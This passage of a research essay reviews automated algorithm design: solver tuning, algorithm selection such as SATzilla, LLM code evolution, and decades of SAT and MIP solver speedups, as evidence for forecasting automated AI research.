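# Lessons from automated algorithm design for forecasting automated AI research

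## What it means to automate the improvement of algorithms

Automated algorithm design is the use of computer programs to choose, tune or invent other programs. Researchers have pursued it mostly since the 1990s, first for programs that solve hard logic and planning problems and then for machine learning models. Since about 2023, they have used language models to write the new code. The field is much older than the current interest in AI systems that do AI research, and it has left a long record of what happened when people gave machines part of the design work. The lessons for AI that improves AI depend on which part of the work the machine took over in each case and what people continued to do.

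### Solvers, heuristics and parameters

An algorithm is a sequence of precise instructions that turns an input into an output and eventually stops. Most problems have many possible algorithms. To find a name in a long list, for example, one can read from the top, read from the bottom, or split the list and search both halves. The example comes from the inaugural lecture at Leiden of Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on automating the choice among algorithms (Hoos (2017), in *Beyond programming*).

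Most experts believe that the time needed to solve a large class of problems, called NP-hard, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Hoos gives the example of finding the shortest round trip past the 107 wall poems of Leiden. There are more than 5.7 × 10¹⁶⁹ possible trips, far too many for any computer to check, yet a good program finds the shortest in about a second on a laptop. The program is this fast because it uses heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search toward promising solutions without any guarantee of being right in a particular case.

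A solver is a program for a whole class of such problems, and an instance is one concrete problem that someone gives to it. Two classes come up again and again in this history. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the question whether one can set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, use this small formula:

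(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause needs at least one true entry. Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false satisfies the formula. Three variables give only eight combinations, but each further variable doubles the number, and the instances that engineers use to verify hardware and software can have tens of thousands of variables. Many SAT solvers set one variable at a time and back up when a clause becomes impossible to satisfy. A plausible heuristic is to start with the variable that occurs most often. In this formula that is x₂, which appears in all four clauses. Setting it to true satisfies three of them, and the fourth then requires only that x₁ and x₃ are not both true. On another formula, the same rule could make the solver spend a long time on combinations that cannot work.

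Mixed-integer programming is the problem of maximising or minimising a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a factory makes a large machine at a profit of 5 and a small one at a profit of 4. The large machine takes 6 hours of labour and 1 tonne of steel, the small one takes 4 hours and 2 tonnes, and the factory has 24 hours and 6 tonnes. If it could sell fractions of a machine, the best plan would be 3 large and 1.5 small, for a profit of 21. Rounding down to 1 small machine gives a profit of 19, and rounding up to 2 breaks the labour limit. The best plan with whole machines is 4 large and no small, for a profit of 20. A solver typically finds it by splitting the problem into two parts, one with at most one small machine and one with at least two, and treating each separately. It also needs heuristics, for instance to choose which variable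 to split on.

Heuristics have parameters, which *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2022) describes as design choices that an algorithm's author leaves open. Some are numbers, such as how long a solver searches before it restarts. Others are choices from a set of options, such as which rule selects the next variable. Modern solvers have many parameters. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) reports more than 300 in the SAT solver Lingeling and mentions a study that tuned over 200 in SCIP, a mixed-integer solver. Another SAT solver, Riss, has 214, and even a coarse grid over their values gives 10⁸⁶ combinations.

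### The loop

Nearly all the automated methods run the same loop. It starts from a search space, the set of designs the method can consider. A procedure proposes a candidate from that space. An evaluator, an automatic test, runs the candidate and scores it, and the scores so far guide the next proposal. When the loop has used up its allotted time, money or test runs, it stops and returns the best candidate found.

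Eggensperger and colleagues spell this out for parameter tuning. The tuning program picks a setting θ and an instance π, runs the solver under a time limit, and records a cost c(θ, π), often the running time. Over many such runs it looks for

θ* = the setting θ in Θ that minimises the sum of c(θ, π) over all instances π in Π,

where Θ is the search space and Π the set of instances. A run that hits the time limit has no true running time, so tuners usually count it as ten times the limit and call the resulting average PAR10. In one of the group's experiments the solver Clasp had 75 open parameters, 484 instances for tuning and a limit of 300 seconds, so each failure counted as 3,000 seconds. Their rule of thumb for the budget is at least the time that the untuned solver would need for 200 to 1,000 instances. For a solver that averages a minute per instance, that means roughly 3 to 17 hours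 of computing.

Language models can also propose candidates. In the systems that *AgentDiscover* (2026) surveys, a search algorithm places some past candidates in the model's context, the model writes a new program, and an evaluator runs and scores it. The model is a far more capable proposer than anything in the tuning programs, but it still depends on an automatic score.

### Selecting, configuring, generating

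What differs most between methods is the search space, and with it the share of the design that the machine does.

In algorithm selection, the space is a short list of finished algorithms. For example, there are several standard methods for sorting numbers, and which is fastest can depend on how many numbers there are. A selector measures features of the instance, such as its length, and picks a method accordingly. For SAT, it would pick one of several existing solvers. Its output is always an algorithm that a person has already written, so *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) treats selection as a separate subject from design.

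Algorithm configuration searches over the parameter settings of one algorithm. The result may be a version that nobody has run before, although people wrote every part of it.

Generation produces new algorithms or new parts of them. Before language models, the main tool was genetic programming, which breeds small programs from basic operations and keeps those that score well. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers usually used it to generate a single component, which they inserted into their own template, because the space of complete algorithms was too large to search. Language models loosened that restriction. Saying that they generate algorithms "from scratch" can mislead, though, because they learned from existing code and, as *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) points out, they reuse and recombine it.

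The three overlap, because configuration can assemble a new algorithm if a parameter switches whole components in and out. A wide search space can contain better and stranger designs, but good ones are harder to find in it. Adriaensen and colleagues argue for a narrow space, because people can build decades of research into it and the search then needs less computing. This is a good engineering argument, but building in that research also means that much of the knowledge behind the result existed before the search began.

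### What stays outside the loop

People have to decide which problem is worth solving, build the search space, write the evaluator, and interpret the winning design. Hoos presents this division of labour as a strength, because people can spend their time devising options while the machine tests which ones work. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) treats it more as a drawback, because methods that predate language models still required substantial human effort to design the search space, and the need for that expertise could limit further gains.

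*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides the clearest test of how much the work outside the search matters compared with the search itself. In one task, language models wrote programs to push a mathematical bound as low as possible. Under the standard formulation, every method tried, from an elaborate search system to plain repeated sampling, moved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the formulation themselves so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation improved the bound by more than ten times as much as the search had. This is the most striking of a handful of cases, and a rewrite will not always help this much.

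Hints in the prompt matter too. The same group ran one search system on a packing problem, which was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system found the target result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which is full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a bare prompt. Six runs are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the search alone doesn't explain the system's success.

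A faulty evaluator does a different kind of damage, because the search will find settings that exploit the fault. In 2012 Eggensperger and colleagues tuned the SAT solver Glucose for speed and soon had a setting that appeared to beat the state of the art on industrial instances. When they checked it with Glucose's developers, they learned that the setting triggered a bug that made the solver report some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable. A solver can return a wrong answer very quickly, so every answer has to be checked. A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check by plugging in the values. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, the solver has to print a proof that a second program can verify. Much of AI research has no check as easy or as conclusive as these.

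Interpreting results is the least automated part of improving algorithms. Van Stein and colleagues complain that current language-model methods rarely show why a generated algorithm works or which of its components matter. This matters because researchers often get the idea for the next search space from an explanation of an earlier result.

None of these boundaries is permanent. *AgentDiscover* proposes that coding agents not only write the candidates but also plan the search, which people used to fix in advance. Such agents still need an evaluator. How far AI can improve AI depends heavily on how much of this work it can take over. A system that only runs the loop faster will eventually exhaust the search space people built for it, whereas one that also builds good search spaces and evaluators could go further.

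### Why the score must come from unseen instances

A loop that tries many candidates will find some that score well by luck. Suppose that 100 candidates are equally good and that each test score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top score will then be, on average, about 7.5 points too high, and trying more candidates widens the gap. Researchers therefore split their instances into training and test sets before they start. The loop uses only the training instances, and researchers then run only the winner on the test set. If they chose the winner by its test score, the test set would become part of the search and that score would again be inflated.

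Eggensperger and colleagues show that gains from tuning may or may not carry over to new instances. When they compared settings of the solver Clasp on one family of puzzles, the rankings on training and test instances were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. Tuning Lingeling on a mixed set of industrial problems made it faster on the training instances, but the gain did not carry over to the test instances, and the correlation among its tuned settings was 0.15. The Lingeling benchmark made this harder, because its creators used the easier instances for training and kept the hard ones for the test. But practical use can easily be similar, since people tune on problems they can already solve and want to solve the ones they can't.

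The same problem occurs in machine learning. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven large studies. In about 60% of the runs, the final choice did as well on unseen data as any setting that had led earlier in the run. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first setting tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could have gained almost nothing.

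### What a fair comparison with human researchers needs

A claim that a machine beat human researchers is only as strong as the human baseline it was tested against. A solver's default settings are a weak baseline, and Eggensperger and colleagues found cases in which they did worse than settings drawn at random from the search space. If one side of the comparison is carefully tuned, the other should be too.

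Automated methods should also be compared with simple human ideas. Gideoni and colleagues tested several automated methods for designing "scaffolds", arrangements of repeated calls to a language model, on competition mathematics. On held-out questions, all of the resulting scaffolds did worse than asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer. The automated methods had chosen their best scaffolds using small, noisy evaluations. When the researchers re-tested the top candidates more carefully, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

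*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, giving both the same instructions and tools. Comparisons in algorithm design should also use equal conditions, but with the specialists who would otherwise do the job instead of a representative sample.

Equal budgets for people and machines are hard to arrange because the two use different resources. Zhao and colleagues estimate that tailoring an algorithm by hand takes an expert days or weeks, while a tuning program mostly uses computer time. Even comparisons between machines depend on which resource is held equal. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed $20 per problem, one of their simple methods matched or beat the elaborate system ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. The simple methods also finished in one to three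 hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. A sensible contest would give the experts the same instances, computers and calendar time as the program, and would report labour and computing separately.

The last requirement is to count the human work behind the search space. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem includes the best known value, advice on where to put the larger circles, and the names of suitable optimisation routines. Gideoni and colleagues want anyone who announces a discovery to disclose such help. The hidden human contribution is much larger for solvers. Commercial solvers took dozens of person-years to develop, and any speedup a tuning program finds builds on that work.

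A company that wants a faster solver next month can ignore those person-years, because the money is already spent, but a forecaster of AI research has to count them. Growth models of AI progress depend on whether each new round of gains requires more human labour. If a tuning program doubles a solver's speed once, and people must then invent new heuristics before it can do so again, the pace of improvement still depends on people.

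## How fast solvers improved under human researchers, 1990 to 2025

The person-years that researchers put into solvers made them much faster, and that speedup is the baseline for judging automated methods. It is hard to measure because faster computers also made solvers faster. Old solvers also fail on many problems that people now solve routinely, so there is no old running time to compare with the new one.

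### Commercial solvers from 2001 to 2020

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern desktop computer, all with default settings. They tested mixed-integer programming and linear programming, the easier version in which every variable may take fractional values. For each generation, they used the times of the "virtual best solver", a hypothetical solver that matches the fastest real one on every instance.

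On instances that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer speedup averages 22% a year. To measure the effect of hardware separately, the researchers ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the new machine, which was about 20 times faster. The software and hardware gains multiply, so a typical mixed-integer problem that took 15 minutes in 2001 now takes less than a second.

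Koch and colleagues think the factor of 50 understates the gains from better algorithms. That average includes only 105 of their 339 mixed-integer instances. In the newest library they used, the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 instances within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149. If failures are counted with a penalty, as tuning programs do with PAR10, the speedup depends largely on the penalty. On this library, it is 37 with a one-hour limit and each failure counted as one hour, but 8,125 with a 24-hour limit and each failure counted as 2,400 hours. The researchers therefore reported the factor of 50 and the 149 newly solvable instances separately.

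There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers had tuned the newer solvers heavily on these public libraries. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that even an old version of the commercial solver CPLEX reached top performance after its parameters were tuned on public benchmarks. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may therefore come from better default settings, and nobody seems to know how much.

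### Cutting planes and presolving

Robert Bixby, who developed CPLEX and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi, has the longest record of version-by-version measurements. Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports speedups between successive CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2008 that multiply to 29,530-fold, independent of hardware. The largest, nearly tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers implemented decades of published theory, much of it on cutting planes.

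A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional solutions without removing any whole-number solution. Take again the factory that makes large and small machines. If L and S are the numbers it makes of each, its limits are

6L + 4S ≤ 24 (labour) and L + 2S ≤ 6 (steel).

Halving the first and adding the second gives 4L + 4S ≤ 18, or L + S ≤ 4.5. The number of machines has to be whole, so L + S ≤ 4. This new constraint rules out the fractional plan of 3 large and 1.5 small machines. If the solver maximises profit again, still allowing fractions, it gets 4 large machines and no small ones. This is the best whole-number plan, and the solver reaches it without splitting the problem.

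Presolving simplifies a problem before the search starts, for example by dropping constraints that others already imply. It can also make a problem solvable when the search would otherwise never end. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 51 variables, on which a solver examined 32 million subproblems in 1.4 days without making progress. The same difficulty arises in the tiny problem of maximising x + y, where x and y can be any whole numbers, positive or negative, and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. However the solver restricts x, y can shift to keep the sum at one half, so the solver keeps splitting the problem forever. Presolving can divide the constraint by 2 and round the right-hand side down to get x + y ≤ 0, which lets the solver find the answer immediately.

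Ralph Gomory had published general cutting planes by 1958, and other researchers showed in the 1980s that cuts worked on practical problems, but commercial solvers relied on plain splitting until 1998. Huang and colleagues report a 2007 experiment in which researchers switched off one type of cut at a time. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type, slowed the solver most.

This is an encouraging precedent for AI systems that write code quickly, because they might work through such a backlog in far less than forty years. But the gain from a backlog comes only once, and progress after that needs new theory or many small refinements.

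Small refinements added up to large speedups. Bixby's figures show that, from 2009 onward, six version upgrades each made Gurobi between 1.3 and 2.5 times faster, for a combined speedup of 43 times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes the gains in integer programming to decades of incremental improvements and finds no single technique that explains them.

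### Why the growth rates disagree

Bixby combines the CPLEX and Gurobi figures and gets a speedup of about 1.3 million times since 1991, or a factor of 1.8 a year. Speed doubles every 14 months at that rate, and every three and a half years at the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues measured.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the speedup was calculated. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX that found an average speedup of 68-fold. Bixby's test used the same two end versions, the same time limit and a library of the same size, yet multiplying the speedups between successive versions gives a figure in the tens of thousands. The 1991 version solved 15% of the instances and the 2007 version 67%. In a direct comparison, an instance that would have taken the old solver ten years is counted as taking about eight hours, the time limit, which hides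 most of the gain. Multiplying the steps avoids some of this, because harder instances can count once a later version can solve them, but the product is no longer the speedup on any particular set of problems.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby also had a commercial interest in showing progress, but adds that the time limit made the older solvers look better than they were. A rate of 22% a year is the better guide for a user with a fixed set of moderately hard problems, but it is much too low for someone interested in which problems become solvable.

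### Clause learning and watched literals

SAT solvers also improved sharply at about the same time. In the early 1990s the standard method was DPLL, a backtracking search named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. In the late 1990s, solvers that learn from failed attempts replaced it.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not a or not c or d) and (not a or not c or not d). A solver sets a to true, then sets 20 unrelated variables, then sets c to true. The first clause now requires d to be true and the second requires it to be false. A DPLL solver backs up and tries c as false, but it doesn't record why setting c to true failed. In the worst case, it reaches the same contradiction for every combination of the 20 unrelated variables, about a million times. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction to a and c, adds the clause (not a or not c) so that it never sets both to true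 again, and jumps back to the point where it set a.

Learning adds many clauses, and the solver has to detect when a clause has only one entry, or literal, that could still be true, because that literal must then be true. Checking every affected clause after every step is slow. With watched literals, the solver tracks only two literals per clause. It checks the clause only when one of those two becomes false, and then tries to find another literal to watch. In a clause with 100 literals, the other 98 can become false without the solver checking the clause. This makes each step much faster without changing the logic of the search.

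Preprocessing followed in the mid-2000s. Its most effective form removes variables. For example, (x or a) and (not x or b) together imply (a or b). The solver can drop x if replacing all the clauses that contain it with ones derived this way does not increase the number of clauses.

Donald Knuth's solvers help separate these ideas from differences in programming skill, since Knuth implemented several generations of SAT solving in a uniform style. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran them on 200 instances with a limit of 15 minutes each. On a 2019 computer, the DPLL solver solved 4 instances on its own and 45 with a preprocessor. The clause-learning solver solved 98 on its own and 104 with the same preprocessor. Preprocessing therefore added 41 solved instances for the older method but only 6 for the newer one. Koch and colleagues describe similar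 overlaps in integer programming, as well as cases where one technique makes another more useful. It therefore makes little sense to assign each idea a fixed share of the progress.

### New solvers on old computers

In their main experiment, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared progress in software with progress in hardware. They ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better, solving an average of 94 instances against 80. Both groups solved 124 instances if an instance counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solved it.

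The old solvers solved an average of 53 instances on the old computer, and the new solvers solved an average of 191 on the new computer. New hardware alone therefore added 27 instances and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138. One likely reason the combined gain was larger than the sum of the two is that developers write for the machines they have. MapleSat19, the best solver on the 2019 computer, was the worst of the three new ones on the 1999 computer. The contest probably also favoured the old solvers somewhat, because its organisers avoided the very large modern instances that would not run on the old machine.

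In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023) and again in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024), Biere, Fleury and colleagues ran competition winners since 1992 on the same computers, so that faster hardware could not explain the improvement. The table shows how many instances some of these solvers solved in three benchmark sets.

| Solver | 2002 set (100 instances) | 2022 set (400 instances) | Anniversary set (5,355 instances) |
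|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | 3 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 32 | 47 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat, 2006 | 61 | 147 | 2,700 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 74 | 205 | 3,470 |
| Maple, 2019 | 80 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat, 2022 | 80 | 281 | 3,930 |

Biere and colleagues made these runs to answer SAT researchers Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who had argued that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. The table is consistent with both views. Nothing has replaced clause learning, and the largest gains came before 2009. But solvers kept improving, through simplification during the search, better restarts and switching between search modes. The later gains may be larger than they look, because the remaining unsolved instances are the hard ones.

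Biere and colleagues acknowledge that, as competitors and organisers, they have a stake in the result. Comparisons over a single year are also unreliable, because entrants supply many of the benchmarks. On the 2023 set, the 2023 winner solved 285 instances and the 2022 winner solved 232, but on the 2022 set, the 2023 winner solved 272 and the 2022 winner solved 281.

### Where progress slowed

The clearest slowdown is in linear programming. On one production-planning model, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59 seconds on the same computer. In 2017, Bixby saw little progress since 2004. Progress has partly resumed with new hardware. Huang and colleagues describe methods for graphics processors that beat the traditional ones on extremely large problems, though usually at lower precision.

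Koch and colleagues review earlier studies of mixed-integer programming, which found that CPLEX sped up 12-fold from 1997 to 2002 but only 4.7-fold from 2002 to 2012. How much progress slowed is uncertain, because the test sets differ and time limits understate both gains. Koch and colleagues also observe that each new idea helps a smaller share of instances than the last, although every release still brought significant improvements.

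More computing was a poor substitute for better algorithms. In the same study, raising the old solvers' time limit from 2 hours to 24 let them solve just 14 more instances. The 2026 SAT results show a similar pattern. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the parallel solver Mallob solved 300 instances on 32 cores with a 1,000-second limit and 301 on 800 cores with a 200-second limit, although the second setup had five times as much total computing available.

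Recent SAT Competition winners mostly build on the same solver, Kissat. In the 2025 main track, the top three solvers were all versions of Kissat, and they solved 327, 321 and 317 of 400 instances (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in the formula. It solved 276 instances, but from a different set, so the lower number doesn't indicate a decline.

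New solvers can now catch up with established ones quickly. The Chinese solver COPT could not handle integer programming until 2021. Huang and colleagues report rankings in which COPT and two Huawei solvers hold the top three places on the main mixed-integer benchmark. This suggests that much of what the older companies learned over decades is now available to a well-funded newcomer.

Solvers may be an unusually favourable case for algorithmic progress. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six domains, including SAT, chess and factoring, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* identifies commercial optimisation software as the related field with the most measured progress over the period it covers. None of these studies counts the developers who did the work. A steady gain of 22% a year could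 come from a constant number of developers or a growing one, and estimates of the returns to research effort depend on which it was.

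## Choosing among existing solvers automatically, 1976 to 2018

Solver rankings based on averages hide large differences between instances. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2019) note in *Automated algorithm selection* that for practically any intensely studied problem, different algorithms are best on different instances. People usually run the solver with the best average, so they don't use solvers that are poor overall but excellent on a few instances. A program that picks a solver for each instance can use all of them, without anyone having to write a new solver.

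### Rice's problem and the no-free-lunch theorems

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, set out the general task in a technical report, and the published version followed in 1976. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, state it as finding

s* = the rule s that minimises the sum of m(s(i), i) over all instances i,

where s(i) is the algorithm that the rule picks for instance i and m is the cost of running it, for example in seconds. The features that guide the choice have to be cheap to measure, because measuring them takes time too.

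People sometimes justify selection with the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no optimisation algorithm outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose two boxes may each hold a prize, which gives four cases. Opening the left box first finds a prize immediately in two of them, and so does opening the right box first. Neither order is better until one knows something about the boxes. If the right box holds a prize only if the left one does, three cases remain, and opening the left box first finds a prize immediately in two of them, while opening the right box first does so in one.

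The theorems do not show that all solvers are equally good on the problems people actually have. As van Stein and colleagues explain, any restriction on the class of problems introduces structure that some algorithms can exploit. The theorems also apply to selectors, which are algorithms themselves. A selector can work only if instances with similar features tend to favour the same solver, which has to be tested by experiment.

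### How SATzilla chooses a solver

SATzilla, from a group at the University of British Columbia, was one of the first selectors to do well in open competition. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes the version the group entered in 2007. They chose seven existing solvers by hand and ran them on 4,811 instances from earlier competitions, with a limit of 20 minutes per run.

SATzilla computes 48 features of each instance. Some are simple statistics, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. Others come from probing, or running a solver for about a second and recording its progress. A separate model for each solver then predicts the logarithm of that solver's running time as a weighted sum of features and products of features. The logarithm helps because running times on instances of the same size can range from milliseconds to weeks.

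The researchers first fitted the model as if runs that hit the time limit had finished exactly at the limit. They then replaced each of those times with the model's expected run time, given that the run had exceeded the limit, and refitted the model. They repeated these two steps until the estimates converged.

On a new random instance, SATzilla first runs two "presolvers", one for 5 seconds and the other for 2. The first solved 48% of the random instances, and the second solved 29% of the rest. If both fail, SATzilla computes the features, predicts each solver's running time and runs the one it predicts will be fastest. When the features take more than 60 seconds to compute, as they did for 19% of industrial instances, it switches to a fixed backup solver.

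People still did much of the work. Xu and colleagues write that finding useful features generally requires a domain expert. They picked the presolvers by hand in 2007, but a later version of their system chose them automatically by testing 288 combinations.

### The single best and the virtual best solver

Researchers judge a selector by comparing it with the virtual best solver, which uses the best solver for each instance, and the single best solver, which is the one with the best average. In this example, with times in seconds, the selector chooses wrongly only on the second instance.

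| Instance | Solver A | Solver B | Virtual best | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 340 | 343.3 | 10 | 13.3 |

Solver A is the single best. The share of the gap that the selector closes is

(single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best) = (340 − 13.3) / (340 − 10) = 99%.

The selector is wrong on a third of the instances but still gets nearly all of the possible gain. If its one mistake had been on the first instance, it would have averaged 340 seconds and closed none of the gap. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a selector, so SATzilla's 2011 version weighted each training example by the time a wrong choice would waste.

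SATzilla won five medals, three of them gold, at each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT Competitions. Xu, Hutter and colleagues later rebuilt SATzilla from the ordinary solvers in the 2011 competition (*Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*). The table shows the percentage of instances solved, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| 2011 category | Single best | SATzilla | Virtual best | Gap closed |
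|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 71.7 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 28% |
| Crafted | 49.7 | 66.0 | 76.3 | 61% |
| Random | 60.3 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 94% |

Xu and colleagues themselves compare SATzilla with the gold medallists and get 27.7%, 53.2% and 90.1%. The figures for crafted and random instances are lower because the medallist there, 3S, was also a selector. SATzilla had an advantage over 3S because Xu and colleagues had trained it on other instances from the same competition.

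### The ceiling

A selector can't beat the virtual best of the solvers it chooses from. In the example, no selector choosing between A and B can average less than 10 seconds. If someone writes a solver C that takes 1 second on every instance, C alone is ten times faster than a perfect selector between A and B.

Something like this happened in 2011. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues point out in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* that the new solver Glucose 2 beat the selectors and other combined solvers on application instances. The makers of those selectors and combined solvers could only build on solvers that were already public, so the only version of Glucose available to them was the older Glucose 1.

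The ceiling can be very high. In the 2017 selection challenge, the virtual best solver was on average about 32 times faster than the single best on the problem sets where speed counted. The ceiling also rises when people write new solvers, and a selector can then be retrained with little effort. An updated SATzilla with newer solvers and training data solved 87.4% of crafted instances, up from 80.4%. Better selection methods, together with four more solvers, brought this to 95.6%. This matters for forecasting because selection gets more out of the solvers people have already written but doesn't produce new ones.

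### Giving credit to the solvers inside

When a selector uses many solvers, it is not obvious which of them matter. Judging solvers by their standalone performance overrates near-copies of a good solver. Xu and colleagues proposed measuring each solver's marginal contribution instead, which is how much worse the selector does without it.

Solvers' marginal contributions to SATzilla differ sharply from their competition rankings. Sol came 11th of 24 on crafted instances, yet removing it would have reduced the share of instances SATzilla solved by 8.1 percentage points. Removing the winner of the application category reduced the share by only 0.4 points, because similar solvers could replace it. But marginal contribution can undervalue similar solvers, and if two are identical, neither gets any credit. Two nearly identical versions of the solver March contributed 0.0 and 0.2 points individually,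 but 4.0 points together.

Fréchette and colleagues solve this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward fairly. It imagines the solvers joining one at a time, records how much each adds when it joins, and averages this over all possible orders. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, add a temporal version, which allows only the orders in which the solvers could have appeared historically. They illustrate the measures with four solvers and three instances:

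| Solver | Year | Solves | Standalone | Marginal | Shapley | Temporal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | x₁, x₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2015 | x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2015 | x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2017 | x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solver 1 is the most useful to own, but in 2015 people could already solve everything it solves. The temporal value therefore measures progress better. Kotthoff and colleagues applied this measure to versions of the sorting method Quicksort and found that the original 1961 versions brought the largest gain. Later gains were several orders of magnitude smaller, although a fundamentally different version in 2009 improved on the previous best more than earlier refinements had.

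In the analysis by Fréchette and colleagues, the Shapley values add up exactly to the score of the virtual best solver, so all the credit goes to human-written solvers and none to the selector. This is reasonable for judging solvers, but it ignores that nobody could achieve most of that score without a selector.

### How competitions responded

Combined solvers, or portfolios, soon won many of the prizes. In 2011, 3S and ppfolio, which simply runs several solvers in parallel, won 7 gold and 16 other medals across 18 categories. SATzilla's developers had by then withdrawn from the main contest because they did not want to discourage new work on solvers, as they explained in *SATzilla Results from the Data Analysis Track of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011).

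The organisers then restricted portfolios. At the SAT Competition (2013), entries in the core tracks could use at most two solving engines, and larger portfolios had to enter an open track. The SAT Race (2019) excluded any combination of solvers written by different groups. Its organisers didn't want entries that merely call other people's solvers, and they wanted more new code at a time when most solvers built on MiniSat. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* are somewhat looser. They allow combinations of different solving methods, such as clause learning and local search, and exempt the cloud track.

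The bans reflect the ceiling, because a selector needs a supply of varied solvers, and researchers have less reason to write them if the selector wins all the medals. Xu and colleagues had instead suggested judging portfolios separately and giving medals to the solvers that contribute most to them. Other fields let selectors compete. One selector won the open track of the main constraint-programming contest every year from 2015 to 2017, and another won a first place at the 2018 planning competition.

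### The selection challenges of 2015 and 2017

Lindauer and colleagues describe two contests between selectors, each with eight entries from four groups. The 2015 contest used 13 sets of problems and the 2017 contest used 11, most of them new. The best system closed about 67% of the gap in 2015 and about 62% in 2017, measured by average PAR10. The 2017 problems were more varied and probably harder, but performance barely changed on the one set that both contests used.

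More effort on the selectors improved results only slightly. AutoFolio, a 2015 entry that searches automatically for the best selection method and settings, left 39.0% of the gap open after 12 hours of training and 37.5% after 48. A simple method without tuning left 39.5% open, compared with 36.6% for the winner. In 2011, Nikolić's *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* presented a selector based on the most similar known instances and described it as simpler and more efficient than SATzilla.

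Luck also affected the 2017 result. The organisers reran the winner, ASAP.v2, on one problem set with 1,500 different random seeds and found that it had less than a 0.5% chance of scoring as well as it did. With its median score on that set, it would have come third overall.

Some of the remaining gap may not be real. Many solvers for random instances make random choices, so their times vary from run to run. If the data contain only one run per solver, the virtual best solver's score partly reflects lucky runs, which a selector can't predict. Lindauer and colleagues recommended dropping one problem set for this reason.

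### Whether strong single solvers have reduced the gain

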